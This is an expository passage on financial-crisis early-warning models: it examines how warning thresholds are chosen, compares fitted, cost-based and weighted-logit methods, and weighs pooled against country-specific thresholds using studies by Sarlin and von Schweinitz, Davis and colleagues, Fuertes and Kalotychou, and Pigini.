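Randomisation tests can show that a score is too high to be luck, but they leave the policymaker with a threshold chosen by looking at past crises. The usual method, which Holopainen and Sarlin (2015) also follow in *Toward robust early-warning models*, is to estimate crisis probabilities and then search for the threshold that would have given the policymaker the smallest loss. Von Schweinitz, who helped to develop the randomisation tests, later argued with Peter Sarlin that researchers should give up this search and take the threshold from the policymaker's preferences alone (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2017, *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*). Some of the results are different in the journal version of this working paper (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2021).

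### High scores from random data

In Sarlin and von Schweinitz's first simulation, an event occurs with a probability of 50 per cent in every period, regardless of the explanatory variables. They fitted a probit model (a close relative of the logit) to these data and then searched for the best threshold. The true usefulness of such a model is zero, but in the working paper it scored 0.03 with 100 observations, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.0018 with 10,000.

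The scores look small because they measure absolute rather than relative usefulness. When the weights are equal and events occur half the time, perfect warnings would score only 0.25, so a score of 0.03 is a relative usefulness of 0.12. Each score comes from a single simulated dataset. The journal version reports scores of 0.055, 0.0115 and 0.0034 for the same three sample sizes, and 0.055 is a relative usefulness of 0.22, even though the data were pure noise. The fitted thresholds in that version were 0.43, 0.47 and 0.50, although the same process generated the data each time.

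The probit coefficients first fit chance patterns in the sample, and the search then picks the threshold at which those patterns look best. Both effects shrink as the sample grows, but crisis samples contain few independent events. The smallest simulated sample has 100 independent observations, including about 50 events. If the 22 crises in Beutel and colleagues' data amount to only nine or ten independent ones, their data are closer to that sample than to the simulated one with 1,000 observations.

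### A threshold from costs alone

Sarlin and von Schweinitz use a slightly different loss function from the one introduced earlier. It counts errors as shares of all N observations, not as error rates:

L = μ × (missed pre-crisis quarters / N) + (1 − μ) × (false alarms / N).

Here μ is the cost of missing one pre-crisis quarter, and 1 − μ is the cost of one false alarm. (The text of both versions sometimes attaches μ to false alarms, but the formulas attach it to missed crises.)

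Suppose the policymaker knows that the probability of a crisis within the warning window is p. A warning will be false with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − μ)(1 − p). Staying silent has an expected cost of μp. Warning is cheaper if

μp > (1 − μ)(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1 − μ.

At μ = 0.8, a missed quarter weighs four times as much as a false alarm, and the best threshold is 20 per cent. If the probability is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 0.24 without a warning and 0.14 with one, so the policymaker should warn. If it is 10 per cent, the losses are 0.08 and 0.18, so the policymaker should not warn.

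Past crises do not appear anywhere in this argument. The working paper has a more formal version that covers all quarters at once. Let f(p) describe how common each probability is and let λ be the threshold. Misses come from quarters below λ and false alarms from quarters above it, so the expected loss is

L(λ) = μ ∫₀^λ p f(p) dp + (1 − μ) ∫_λ^1 (1 − p) f(p) dp.

Its derivative with respect to λ is f(λ) × [λ − (1 − μ)], which is zero at λ = 1 − μ whatever the shape of f. A country that is usually in danger should therefore have the same threshold as one that is usually safe, but will be above it more often.

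Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the formula to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 work on when to treat a patient who may be ill. They also cite an American guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs once a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66 per cent. The threshold is low because missing a cancer is much worse than treating a healthy woman.

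The more general medical formula divides the cost of needless treatment by the sum of that cost and the net benefit of treating a patient who is ill. Sarlin and von Schweinitz assume that a correct warning costs nothing, but banks have to hold the extra capital whether or not a crisis follows. If a missed crisis costs 80, a false alarm costs 20 and acting on a correct warning also costs 20, the net benefit of a correct warning is 60 and the threshold rises from 20 to 25 per cent.

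The formula also changes if the policymaker weighs error rates, as in the earlier sections. Call the weight on the miss rate θ, to keep it apart from μ, and let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of pre-crisis and calm quarters. The best threshold is then

(1 − θ)P₁ / [(1 − θ)P₁ + θP₂].

With equal weights the formula gives P₁, which is 9.6 per cent in Beutel and colleagues' sample. This is close to the 11 per cent that their search found, and it explains why the best threshold for their logit was so low.

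It also means that μ = 0.8 is less extreme than it sounds. If a fifth of all quarters are pre-crisis, it gives the two error rates equal weight. But a threshold based on error rates moves whenever a new wave of crises changes P₁, so Sarlin and von Schweinitz prefer to count individual errors.

### Putting the costs into the estimation

Their other proposal brings in the preferences a step earlier. A logit or probit normally uses the coefficients under which the observed history would have been most likely. In the weighted version, each pre-crisis quarter counts with weight μ and each calm quarter with weight 1 − μ, so at μ = 0.8 a pre-crisis quarter has four times the influence of a calm one. This raises the fitted values. If the model is right, a quarter with a true probability of p gets a fitted value of

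μp / [μp + (1 − μ)(1 − p)],

which is 50 per cent exactly when p = 1 − μ. The policymaker can therefore warn at 50 per cent whatever the value of μ.

A weighted model and a fixed threshold give the same warnings when the model is correct and there is plenty of data. They can differ when the model is an approximation, because the weights change which quarters the model fits most closely. At μ = 0.5, all quarters have the same weight and the two methods are identical.

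Weighting lets a researcher count larger economies more heavily, on the grounds that a missed crisis there does more damage. But the fitted values are no longer probabilities, and policymakers with different preferences need separate estimates. With a fixed threshold, they can all use the same probabilities and disagree only about when to act.

### The main simulation

To compare the three methods, Sarlin and von Schweinitz simulated data with three independent, normally distributed indicators, only one of which affects the probability of an event. That probability averages slightly below 25 per cent. They used 21 sample sizes between 100 and 10,000, fitted the models to half of each sample and scored them on the other half. In the smallest samples, the half used for fitting has 50 observations and about 12 events, which is not far from a typical crisis study.

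As the samples grow, the fitted threshold approaches 1 − μ on average, which matches the derivation. But it varies widely from one sample to the next, and considerable uncertainty remains even in large samples.

Scores are much higher on the data used to fit the model than on held-out data. With unlimited data, the best possible relative usefulness in this set-up is about 0.48 for μ = 0.8. The plots of average scores run from 0.48 to 0.60 for the halves used in fitting, and from 0.34 to 0.46 for the held-out halves. Small samples give the highest scores in-sample and the lowest out-of-sample. For a policymaker with μ = 0.2, who mostly wants to avoid false alarms, even perfect knowledge of the probabilities would give a relative usefulness of only about 0.05. The held-out averages for this case are plotted on a scale from −0.3 to 0, so with few data such a policymaker would do better to ignore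 the model.

On average, fixed thresholds and weighted models did better than fitted thresholds on the held-out data. Their in-sample scores were lower, but closer to their true performance.

Data from real patients similarly show how much choosing the best threshold in a sample can exaggerate a test's accuracy. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew samples from a large pooled dataset and chose the best cut-off score separately in each one. In samples of 100 people, the share of depressed patients that the questionnaire detected appeared 6.4 percentage points higher than with a cut-off of 8 in the full dataset, the standard of comparison. The excess was 4.9 points in samples of 200, 2.2 points in samples of 500 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. The share of people without depression whom the test correctly cleared differed from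 the standard by less than one point at every sample size, probably because these people are the majority, like calm quarters in crisis data, so there is more evidence about them.

### Small majorities and larger average gains

Fixed thresholds do better on average, but they beat the fitted threshold in only slightly more than half of the simulated samples, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Sarlin and von Schweinitz attribute this to chance variation in the data, which makes the threshold fitted to the first half too high or too low. About half the time, chance variation in the second half favours a threshold that is off in the same direction, and the fitted threshold does slightly better than the fixed one. The rest of the time it favours the opposite direction, and the fitted threshold does much worse.

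Suppose, as an invented example, that μ = 0.8, so the right threshold is 20 per cent, but the search has produced 28 per cent. The two thresholds give different results only for quarters with a probability between those values. Suppose there are 12 such quarters, independent of each other and each with a 24 per cent chance of being pre-crisis. The fixed threshold gives a warning in all 12 and the fitted one in none. The fixed threshold has the lower loss if three or more of the quarters turn out to be pre-crisis, which has a 58 per cent chance of happening. On average, its loss is 1.5 units lower than the fitted threshold's in those cases and 0.9 units higher in the rest.

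So the correct threshold, applied to the correct probabilities, would still lose 42 per cent of the time in this example. A single crisis wave is not enough to establish which method is better, because it is only one draw and the crises within it are not independent.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz repeated the simulation under many other assumptions, including correlated and slow-moving variables, heavy-tailed distributions, stronger and weaker indicators, and a model without the one informative variable. The results were nearly identical. But almost all these variations leave the probit model correct. Even without the informative variable, a probit on the other two still gives accurate probabilities, because those two are correlated with it and everything is normally distributed. They deliberately used the wrong form of model only once, when they fitted a logit to data from a probit, and they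 call that error very mild. They also drew the events independently given the variables, so no common shock pushed many countries into crisis together.

### Two replications with real crises

Sarlin and von Schweinitz then replicated two published models. The first, by Lo Duca and Peltonen, covers systemic financial crises in 28 countries (18 emerging and 10 advanced) from 1990 to 2010, with 1,729 quarterly observations and 14 indicators. Lo Duca and Peltonen count a crisis when a country's financial stress index exceeds its 90th percentile for that country. Data up to early 2005 were used for fitting, and the test period included the run-up to the global financial crisis.

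The working paper fitted the model once and tested it on the quarters up to mid-2007. When μ was 0.7 or more, compared with the fitted threshold, weighting raised relative usefulness by 0.10 on average and the fixed threshold raised it by 0.03. When μ was below 0.5, the scores were mostly negative with every method.

For the journal they extended the test to mid-2009, re-estimated the model every quarter with the data up to that date, and shortened the warning window from two years to six quarters. The relative usefulness of all three methods was then negative:

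| μ | Fitted threshold | Weighted logit | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.470 | −0.463 | −0.402 |
| 0.5 | −0.122 | −0.159 | −0.159 |
| 0.8 | −0.989 | −0.775 | −0.786 |
| 0.95 | −0.807 | −1.075 | −1.112 |

Sarlin and von Schweinitz say their alternatives do better on average in nearly all cases. In this table, the alternatives do better at μ = 0.2 and at μ = 0.8, which they consider the most realistic value, but the fitted threshold does better at 0.5 and 0.95. They attribute the negative scores to crises being much more frequent in the test period than before.

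At μ = 0.8, the model gave warnings more often in calm quarters than in pre-crisis ones with either threshold. With the fitted threshold, it gave a warning in 104 of the 164 pre-crisis quarters (63 per cent) and 132 of the 187 calm ones (71 per cent). With the fixed threshold, the rates were 71 per cent and 78 per cent. The weighted logit gave warnings at almost the same rate in both, 69 per cent of pre-crisis quarters and 68 per cent of calm ones. When a model can no longer tell the two kinds of quarter apart, changing the threshold mostly changes how often it warns, so this test provides weak evidence on how to set thresholds.

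The alternatives did better in individual cases. In Hong Kong, they would have warned of the coming crisis four quarters earlier than the fitted threshold, which would have picked it up only half a year ahead. Sarlin and von Schweinitz also resampled the estimation data 1,000 times in blocks of 12 quarters. At μ = 0.8, the weighted logit beat the fitted threshold in 81 per cent of these draws, and the fixed threshold beat it in 71 per cent. Resampling allows for luck in the estimation data, but every draw was tested on the same period, which was dominated by one global crisis.

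The second model, by Berg and Pattillo, covers currency crises in 23 emerging economies from 1986 to 1996, with five monthly indicators and a 24-month window. The test period, from May 1995 to the end of 1996, makes up about 15 per cent of the observations but contains nearly a quarter of the pre-crisis months, because the Asian crisis was approaching. In the working paper, the fixed threshold strongly outperformed the fitted one for most values of μ. In the journal version, the alternatives to the fitted threshold mostly did better, but the fitted threshold did better over a wider range of preferences than it had with the financial crises. Sarlin and von Schweinitz suggest that fitting the threshold did less harm here because the currency crises were more evenly spread over time and the fitted threshold moved less.

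The claims also became more cautious over the years. *Signaling Crises*, an earlier paper, states in its abstract that weighting "strongly improves" out-of-sample performance. In the 2017 abstract, the claim is only that the alternatives improve it, and by 2021 it is that their performance is "similar or better", which is the description that best fits the evidence.

### When the threshold moves and the economy does not

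The case against fitted thresholds is stronger on stability. As Sarlin and von Schweinitz re-estimated Lo Duca and Peltonen's model from 2005 to 2009, the best threshold for μ = 0.8 varied between about 13 and 28 per cent. They found no systematic link between this variation and the frequency of crises, and concluded that it was mostly noise.

A country whose estimated crisis probability stayed at 20 per cent would get a warning in the quarters when the threshold was 13 per cent and none when it was 28 per cent, although nothing in its economy had changed. If capital requirements followed the signal, a central bank would find it hard to explain why the country's banks had to build up capital at one date and could release it at another, when the only difference was how the model happened to fit past crises, many of them in other countries.

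The movement in the threshold also changes the preferences the policymaker is in effect acting on. A threshold of 13 per cent is right for someone who thinks a missed quarter is 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and 28 per cent is right for someone who thinks it is 2.6 times as bad. The policymaker in this exercise chose a ratio of four and never revised it.

A fixed threshold removes this source of variation, but the warnings can still change. Each new crisis also changes the model's coefficients, so the country's estimated probability may rise from 18 to 22 per cent with no change in its economy. Sarlin and von Schweinitz would call that legitimate, since new crises provide information about the risks. That is reasonable if the new estimate is closer to the truth, but with so few crises the coefficients are noisy too.

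The signals approach has this problem in a sharper form, because an indicator such as the credit gap is not a probability. Sarlin and von Schweinitz extend their method to it by treating each indicator as a model with one variable. In a logit, the warning level x* of the indicator is then

x* = [ln((1 − μ)/μ) − a] / b,

where a and b are the estimated constant and slope. Take μ = 0.8 and invented estimates of a = −3 and b = 0.15. The warning level is a credit gap of 10.8 percentage points. If one more crisis lowered b to 0.12, it would be 13.4. The probability threshold is still 20 per cent, but a bank supervisor watching the credit gap would see the threshold move. The method may still reduce the noise, since a logit uses all the observations to estimate two numbers, while the position of a fitted threshold depends mainly on the few observations close to it.

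### If the probabilities are wrong

The derivation of 1 − μ assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that crises follow about 20 per cent of the quarters that the model gives a 20 per cent probability. Sarlin and von Schweinitz acknowledge that clustered crises can easily bias the estimates and that a fixed threshold is more vulnerable to this bias than the other methods.

The Lo Duca and Peltonen data illustrate how large the error could be. The share of pre-crisis quarters rose from 19 per cent in the fitting period to 36 per cent in the test period. Suppose this was the only change, and the indicators behaved as they had in the past, both before crises and in calm times. A quarter with an estimated probability of 20 per cent would then have had a true probability of about 37 per cent. A policymaker who meant to act at 20 per cent would have waited until the risk was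 nearly twice as high. Fitting the threshold to the earlier data would not have solved this, because it would have relied on the same years, when pre-crisis quarters were less common.

Calibration is also difficult to check. Even with 50 independent quarters that each had a true 20 per cent chance of being pre-crisis, the observed pre-crisis share would typically fall between 9 and 31 per cent. That range is wider than the one over which the fitted threshold varied. Those 50 quarters would contain ten independent crises on average, roughly the effective number in the whole sample of Beutel and colleagues.

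The advantage of fitted thresholds is that they can correct a consistent error in a model's probabilities without anyone having to understand it. If the probabilities are always half of what they should be, a policymaker using a fixed threshold of 20 per cent would not act until the true risk was 40 per cent. Searching a long enough record would show that 10 per cent works better. But fitted thresholds are also noisy, so whether they are better than fixed ones depends on how many crises there are to learn from.

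Dominitz and Manski examine this problem in general, using medical treatment as their main example. They judge a method by its maximum regret, which is the most it could lose, in expectation, relative to a decision-maker who knows the true probabilities. If the model is correct and the sample very large, the cost-based threshold has a maximum regret of zero whatever the preferences are. A researcher can then publish the probabilities and leave each decision-maker to set a threshold. If the model is wrong, the cost-based threshold may not be the best, and choosing the model and the threshold together sometimes gives a lower maximum regret. In their computations, wrong models with suitable thresholds often came close to zero regret, provided that risk was known never to fall as the patient characteristic increased. This result doesn't support the usual search for the threshold that best fits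 one past sample, because Dominitz and Manski choose thresholds to guard against the worst case.

Another response to wrong probabilities is to stop estimating them. Elliott and Lieli (2013) pointed out that a decision-maker needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. They proposed fitting a model directly to the decision-maker's utility, and in their simulations this brought large gains when the usual probability model was wrong. But they also found that their method overfits more than the usual one. Su (2019), in *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction*, tried to reduce the overfitting with a penalty for complex models. In Su's simulations, a suitable data-dependent penalty did better than cross-validation, and better than several standard methods when the probability model was wrong.

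Su also notes that when a model is flexible enough to separate all the events in a sample from the non-events, there are no errors left to weigh, so the decision-maker's preferences no longer affect the result. This is a practical concern with a handful of crises and a dozen indicators. A policymaker who worries most about missing a crisis and one who worries most about false alarms could end up with the same rule, which would suit neither of them when the next crisis came.

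### Choices that remain open

A researcher who fixes the threshold in advance can still choose the crisis dates, the window and the indicators to fit past crises. If they try 60 indicators and keep the five that best fit the past, the estimated probabilities will be too extreme, and fixing the threshold at 20 per cent will not correct them. Sarlin and von Schweinitz used the indicators from the two published models, so their tests do not measure this kind of overfitting.

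Sarlin later worked on this part of the problem with Lang and Peltonen in *A framework for early-warning modeling with an application to banks*, which models distress at European banks. They chose the indicators with a regularised logit, which shrinks coefficients towards zero unless the data strongly support them, and used cross-validation to decide how much to shrink them.

A threshold set from μ can still depend on past crises. Sarlin and von Schweinitz intend μ to be the policymaker's own judgement, made beforehand, but they note that researchers often set it close to the share of calm periods in the sample. If μ equals that share, the threshold, 1 − μ, equals the share of pre-crisis periods and changes with every new wave of crises. A researcher who tries several values of μ and reports the one with the best score is searching for a threshold again. To avoid this, the policymaker would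 have to state, before seeing which answer would have worked in 2008, how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed crisis.

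## Comparisons of pooled and country-specific thresholds

Researchers have to decide which countries' crises to learn from, whether they fit a threshold to past crises or derive it from costs. A typical country in these studies has had one or two crises, or none. If a country has had one crisis, a researcher can always catch it by setting the threshold just below the indicator's level before that crisis, but then has no other crisis to test the threshold on. A pooled threshold, estimated from many countries together, draws on more crises but assumes that the countries are alike.

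Chance inflates the measured performance of country-specific thresholds much more than that of pooled ones. Suppose that 20 countries have had one crisis each, and that an indicator unrelated to crises gives one reading before each crisis. Within a country, that reading is equally likely to fall anywhere among the calm-period readings, so a threshold just below it catches the crisis but gives false alarms in half of the calm periods on average. The indicator contains no information, yet its relative usefulness is 0.5 at equal weights. If the researcher has to use the same percentile in all 20 countries, chance produces a relative usefulness of only about 0.13.

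Country-specific thresholds cannot do worse than a common one on the data used to choose them, because the common threshold is an option for every country. Davis and Karim (2008), in *Comparing early warning systems for banking crises*, found that choosing thresholds country by country improved the prediction of crises. If the scores were in-sample, they would have improved even with useless indicators.

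### From one threshold for all to one for each

Davis, Karim and Liadze (2011), in *Should multivariate early warning systems for banking crises pool across regions?*, studied 29 banking crises in 20 emerging economies, six in Asia and 14 in Latin America. The details here come from the working-paper version, *Banking Crises in Asia and Latin America* (2010). Three of the countries had no crisis, eight had one, seven had two, Bolivia had three and Argentina had four. Their sample shows how quickly the evidence thins out as a researcher allows countries to differ:

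| Option | What may differ between countries | Crises to estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| One common value | Nothing | 29 |
| One common percentile | The threshold value, set by each country's own history of the indicator | 29 |
| Regional groups | Everything, between regions | 20 in Latin America, 9 in Asia |
| Country effects in a logit | The general level of risk | 29 for the indicators, 0 to 4 for each country's level |
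| Separate models | Everything | 0 to 4 |

A single threshold for all countries is often implausible. Davis and colleagues used a computer to find the ratio of credit to GDP that best separated dangerous years from safe ones. The ratio was 26 per cent in Latin America and 60 per cent in Asia, in both cases after splitting the data by other indicators. A common threshold of 26 per cent could leave a country with a large banking system under permanent warning.

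Alessi and Detken also tried setting each country's threshold at the same percentile of its own past readings. This adjusts for the size of the country's banking system, but it also makes warnings about equally frequent everywhere. At the 90th percentile, Singapore, which had no crisis in this sample, would be under warning about as often as Argentina.

Country effects give each country its own constant in a logit model, while the indicators have the same effect everywhere. In the previous section's example, a constant of −3 put the warning level at a credit gap of 10.8 percentage points. With the same slope and preferences, a safer country with a constant of −4 would get a warning only at 17.4 points. Country effects therefore set country-specific thresholds without requiring a separate model for each country. Fully separate models are rare because each would have so little data to fit.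 Fuertes and Kalotychou (2004), in *Modelling Sovereign Debt Crises Using Panels*, consider analysing single countries unfeasible.

### Partial pooling

A researcher can also combine a country's own record with everyone else's. Suppose that the right threshold varies between countries with variance τ², and that each crisis gives a noisy reading of the right threshold for its country, with variance σ². For a country with n crises, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

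w × (the country's own average) + (1 − w) × (the average of all countries),

where

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

The weight w rises with the true differences between countries (τ²) and falls with the noise (σ²). If σ² = 4τ², w is 0.2 for a country with one crisis and 0.5 for a country with four. If the average across all countries is a credit gap of 10 percentage points and a country's only crisis came at a gap of 20, its threshold should be 12. With four crises at an average gap of 20, its threshold should be 15. A country with no crises gets the all-country average of 10.

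To see what this gains, let τ be 3 percentage points and σ be 6, and treat the general average as known exactly. The typical errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Crises in the country | w | Own record only | General average only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

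When a country has had only one crisis, relying on its own record doubles the error compared with using the average across countries, even though countries differ. The country's own record is more accurate only after more than four crises, and none of the 20 countries had that many.

The ratio of 4 is only an illustration, because the true ratio is hard to estimate. A researcher can separate σ² from τ² only by comparing crises within the same country, and only nine of the 20 countries had more than one. If the noise were only as large as the differences between countries, a single crisis would get a weight of 0.5.

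### Asia and Latin America

Davis and colleagues argue against pooling across regions. They compared pooled and regional versions of a logit, the signals approach and a decision tree. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data at the indicator value that best separates crisis years from calm ones. They counted every year of a crisis, so their scores partly measure whether a model detects a crisis that has already begun.

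The best evidence from Davis and colleagues is their logit results for Asia. A model fitted to Asia alone caught 65 per cent of the Asian crisis years and classified 89 per cent of the calm years correctly, while the pooled model caught only 25 per cent of the crisis years and classified 99 per cent of the calm years correctly. At equal weights, the relative usefulness is 0.54 for the Asian model and 0.24 for the pooled one. There is also an economic reason to expect a difference, because Asian companies had borrowed in foreign currency while exchange rates were stable before the 1997 crises, which was not the usual pattern in Latin America. When Davis and colleagues allowed the effects of the indicators to differ between the regions, the differences for credit growth, real interest rates and currency depreciation were statistically significant.

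But all these scores are in-sample, and the Asian model kept seven indicators based on only nine crises, five of which began in 1997 or 1998. One of the seven has the wrong sign, so a country appears safer when its money supply is large relative to its foreign reserves. Davis and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, and overfitting can produce such results. For Latin America, which had 20 crises, a separate logit brought no improvement. It caught only 12 per cent of the crisis years there, and the pooled results imply a similar figure for the pooled model.

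The Asian decision tree caught 46 per cent of crisis years, the Latin American tree 14 per cent and the pooled tree none. These results seem to show an even larger benefit from separating the regions, but the pooled tree scored zero because of its cut-off. Davis and colleagues set the cut-off at the highest crisis probability in any branch of the tree, up to a limit of 50 per cent, and no branch of the pooled tree exceeded that cut-off.

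The published trees include the number of crisis and calm years in every branch, so it is possible to score them again with a better cut-off. At equal weights, the best one is the share of crisis years in the data, as the previous section showed. That is 21 per cent for the pooled tree, 29 per cent for Asia and 18 per cent for Latin America:

| | Crisis years caught (of 119) | False alarms (of 441 calm years) | Relative usefulness |
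|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tree | 101 | 143 | 0.52 |
| Two regional trees | 100 | 117 | 0.58 |

Most of the apparent failure of pooling came from the threshold. The regional trees still perform slightly better, but they had ten final branches in total to fit the data, compared with six for the pooled tree.

The logit comparison has a milder form of the same problem, because Davis and colleagues used a 50 per cent cut-off for every model. With the signals approach, pooling made almost no difference to the results for their best indicator, GDP growth, which signalled 10 per cent of crisis years in Asia and 11 per cent in both Latin America and the pooled sample.

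### Debt crises in 96 countries

The case for pooling rests mainly on forecasts. Fuertes and Kalotychou (2006), in *Early warning systems for sovereign debt crises*, compared 15 logit models of government default in 96 developing economies between 1983 and 2002. The models ranged from a fully pooled one to ones in which the effect of every domestic indicator varied by country and over time. They counted a default when a country's arrears jumped or it rescheduled a large amount of debt, which gave them 175 crisis episodes. They then tried to predict whether a country would be in default at any time in a three-year window. The working-paper version, *The Role of Heterogeneity in Early Warning Systems for Sovereign Debt Crises* (2005), has the full results.

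Fuertes and Kalotychou found that the complex models performed much better in-sample. They ranked the models by two standard criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. The simplest pooled model came 12th on one and 10th on the other, while models with country-specific effects for the domestic indicators were near the top of both. Statistical tests also rejected the assumption that countries or regions were alike. In a model with random country effects, which treats each country's general level of risk as a draw from a common distribution, lasting differences between countries accounted for 63 per cent of the unexplained variation.

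That figure probably overstates how much countries differ. Defaults last for years, and these models did not include whether a country was in default the previous year as a predictor. A country that stays in default for eight years therefore looks permanently prone to default, although it may have had bad luck only once.

Fuertes and Kalotychou then forecast each year from 1996 to 2000, using only the 12 years of data before it. Models that let the effects of indicators vary by country had done well in-sample, but they generally forecast worse than simple benchmarks. With a weight of 0.8 on missed defaults, the best model was a regional one with a separate list of indicators for each region. Its loss corresponds to a relative usefulness of 0.35, compared with 0.27 for the simplest pooled model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

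The ranking changed again when Fuertes and Kalotychou left out countries that had been in default the year before, so that only new defaults counted. The simplest pooled model then scored best on the accuracy of its probabilities. Pooled logit was also the only type of model that made significantly more correct forecasts than always predicting no default. They conclude that "simplicity beats complexity" in forecasting. Their preferred explanation is that the gain in precision from pooling outweighs the error from ignoring real differences, particularly when the data are noisy and economies change unpredictably.

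This is better evidence than any in-sample comparison, but it comes from a single five-year period with overlapping three-year windows. The ranking of the simple models also differed between versions of the study. In the 2004 version, pooled models that allowed for regional or time effects produced the best forecasts.

### Countries that never had a crisis

A model with fixed country effects cannot produce a warning for a country that has never had a crisis. The constant that best fits such a country's record is minus infinity, so its estimated crisis probability is zero whatever its indicators do, and its warning level is infinite. Standard methods drop these countries from the estimation, along with any country that was in the warning state throughout. Fuertes and Kalotychou could therefore use only 53 of their 96 countries in the model with fixed country effects.

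Pigini (2021), in *Penalized maximum likelihood estimation of logit-based early warning systems*, proposed a way to keep them. The data cover 129 countries from 1983 to 2017, and standard country effects would leave only 64 of them. Pigini's method adds a penalty that keeps the constants finite. In the simplest version of this penalty, for a model with no indicators, the estimated probability for a country with k crisis years out of T is

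(k + 0.5) / (T + 1).

The penalty gives a country with no crisis in 35 years an estimate of 1.4 per cent instead of zero. The estimate depends on the length of the country's record, so with only ten years of data it would be 4.5 per cent. The penalty pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent, whereas partial pooling would pull it towards the estimates for other countries.

In Pigini's simulations with 100 countries and ten years of data, the penalised model had an average AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the pooled model (0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that every crisis year is ranked above every calm year). But Pigini built permanent country differences into the simulated data and describes no held-out sample. With 20 years of data, the penalised model's AUC fell to 0.89, while the pooled model's stayed at 0.84. More data should improve the estimates of the country effects, so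 the fall suggests that part of the advantage was overfitting.

The forecasts are more informative. Pigini re-estimated each model every year and predicted banking crises from 2007 to 2014, leaving out 2013, when there were none. The previous year's crisis status was one of the predictors. The counts below use the cut-offs that best balance the share of crisis years caught against the share of warnings that were right:

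| Model | In-sample: caught (of 198) | In-sample: false alarms | Out-of-sample: caught (of 34) | Out-of-sample: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled logit | 143 | 75 | 26 | 18 |
| Random country effects | 143 | 75 | 26 | 18 |
| Country effects, crisis-free countries dropped | 140 | 56 | 24 | 35 |
| Country effects only for countries with crises, all countries kept | 140 | 55 | 14 | 46 |
| Penalised country effects | 139 | 54 | 31 | 7 |

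(Both false alarm totals printed for the fourth model conflict with other figures in the paper, so those two are recalculated.)

The last three models have almost identical in-sample results, but one produced the best forecasts and another the worst. The two models without a penalty could not predict a country's first crisis.

Of the 34 crisis years, only 11 were the first year of a crisis. From 2009 to 2012, when nearly all the crises were continuing ones, the pooled and penalised models each caught 21 of 22 crisis years. The difference comes entirely from 2007, 2008 and 2014, so Pigini's result depends on five country-years: the penalised model caught ten of the 12 crisis years with four false alarms, while the pooled model caught five with 13 false alarms.

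The penalised model's cut-off was 0.06 in 2008 and 0.62 in 2010. Adding two years of data should not move a cut-off that far, so Pigini probably chose the cut-offs using the crises in each test year. A policymaker at the time could not have done that, and would probably have missed more crises or raised more false alarms. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, and the penalised model was well ahead on that measure too, with 0.95 against 0.63 in 2008 and almost 1 against 0.63 in 2014, so it does seem to have ranked the countries better in those years.

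Pigini's findings and those of Fuertes and Kalotychou conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, models with ordinary country effects that discard countries forecast poorly. Pigini got better forecasts from a model that kept every country and let only the general level of risk vary between countries. The models that did worst for Fuertes and Kalotychou also let the effects of the indicators vary, which means estimating far more from each country's few crises.

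Neither study settles whether partial pooling works. The closest equivalent in a logit model is random country effects, which forecast no better than the pooled model in Pigini's test. But they also did no better in the simulations, where the differences between countries were real and large. This suggests that Pigini's predictions used the average effect for every country instead of each country's own estimate, which would discard the information that partial pooling is meant to use.

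### Groups chosen after the crises

Van den Berg, Candelon and Urbain (2008), in *A Cautious Note on the Use of Panel Models to Predict Financial Crises*, question the assumption that the same factors cause crises everywhere. They propose sorting countries into optimal clusters before estimating a model. This is a sensible compromise between pooling all countries and pooling none, but it gives researchers another choice they can fit to past crises. There are 524,287 ways to divide 20 countries into two groups, and some of them will make almost any set of indicators seem to fit past crises well.

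Grouping countries by geographical region carries less risk of overfitting because nobody drew the regions to improve a model's fit. Dawood (2016), in *The Challenge of Predicting Financial Crises*, found that simple pooled models predicted currency, banking and debt crises better when the indicators could differ by region. But a researcher who separates Asia from Latin America after 1997 already knows that a wave of crises has hit Asia, so hindsight may still influence the grouping. Researchers can also combine regions for convenience. Fuertes and Kalotychou grouped Eastern Europe, the Middle East and North Africa because none of the three had enough data for its own model.

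Countries are also more alike in some regions than in others. Fuertes and Kalotychou estimated country effects with a standard deviation of 3.4 across all countries, 2.9 within Africa, 2.7 within Latin America and 1.2 within Asia. This fits the results of Davis and colleagues, whose regional logit helped in Asia but not in Latin America.

A version of the randomisation test could show whether a model improves because the countries in a group are alike. A researcher could draw thousands of the 38,760 possible groups of six from the 20 countries in the study by Davis and colleagues, fit a separate model to each, and count how often the improvement is at least as large as it was for the six Asian countries. If that happened often, the improvement would come more from fitting a small group than from anything Asian economies have in common. Davis and colleagues do not report such a test. If an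 algorithm chose the clusters, it would have to choose new ones in each artificial history for the comparison to be fair.

### A larger sample or a more uniform one

The partial pooling example shows roughly when a threshold from a smaller group of countries is more accurate. With τ² = 9 and σ² = 36, a threshold averaged over 29 independent crises in different countries has an error variance of 9 + 45/29, or about 10.6, for a new country. If a region has half the variance between countries, so that τ² is 4.5, a threshold averaged over n crises there has an error variance of 4.5 + 40.5/n, which is lower than 10.6 once n reaches seven.

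Asia's nine crises would be just enough for a regional threshold to be better than the pooled one. But if the five that began in 1997 and 1998 were really one event, the region would have only five independent crises, its error variance would be 12.6, and the pooled threshold would be better.

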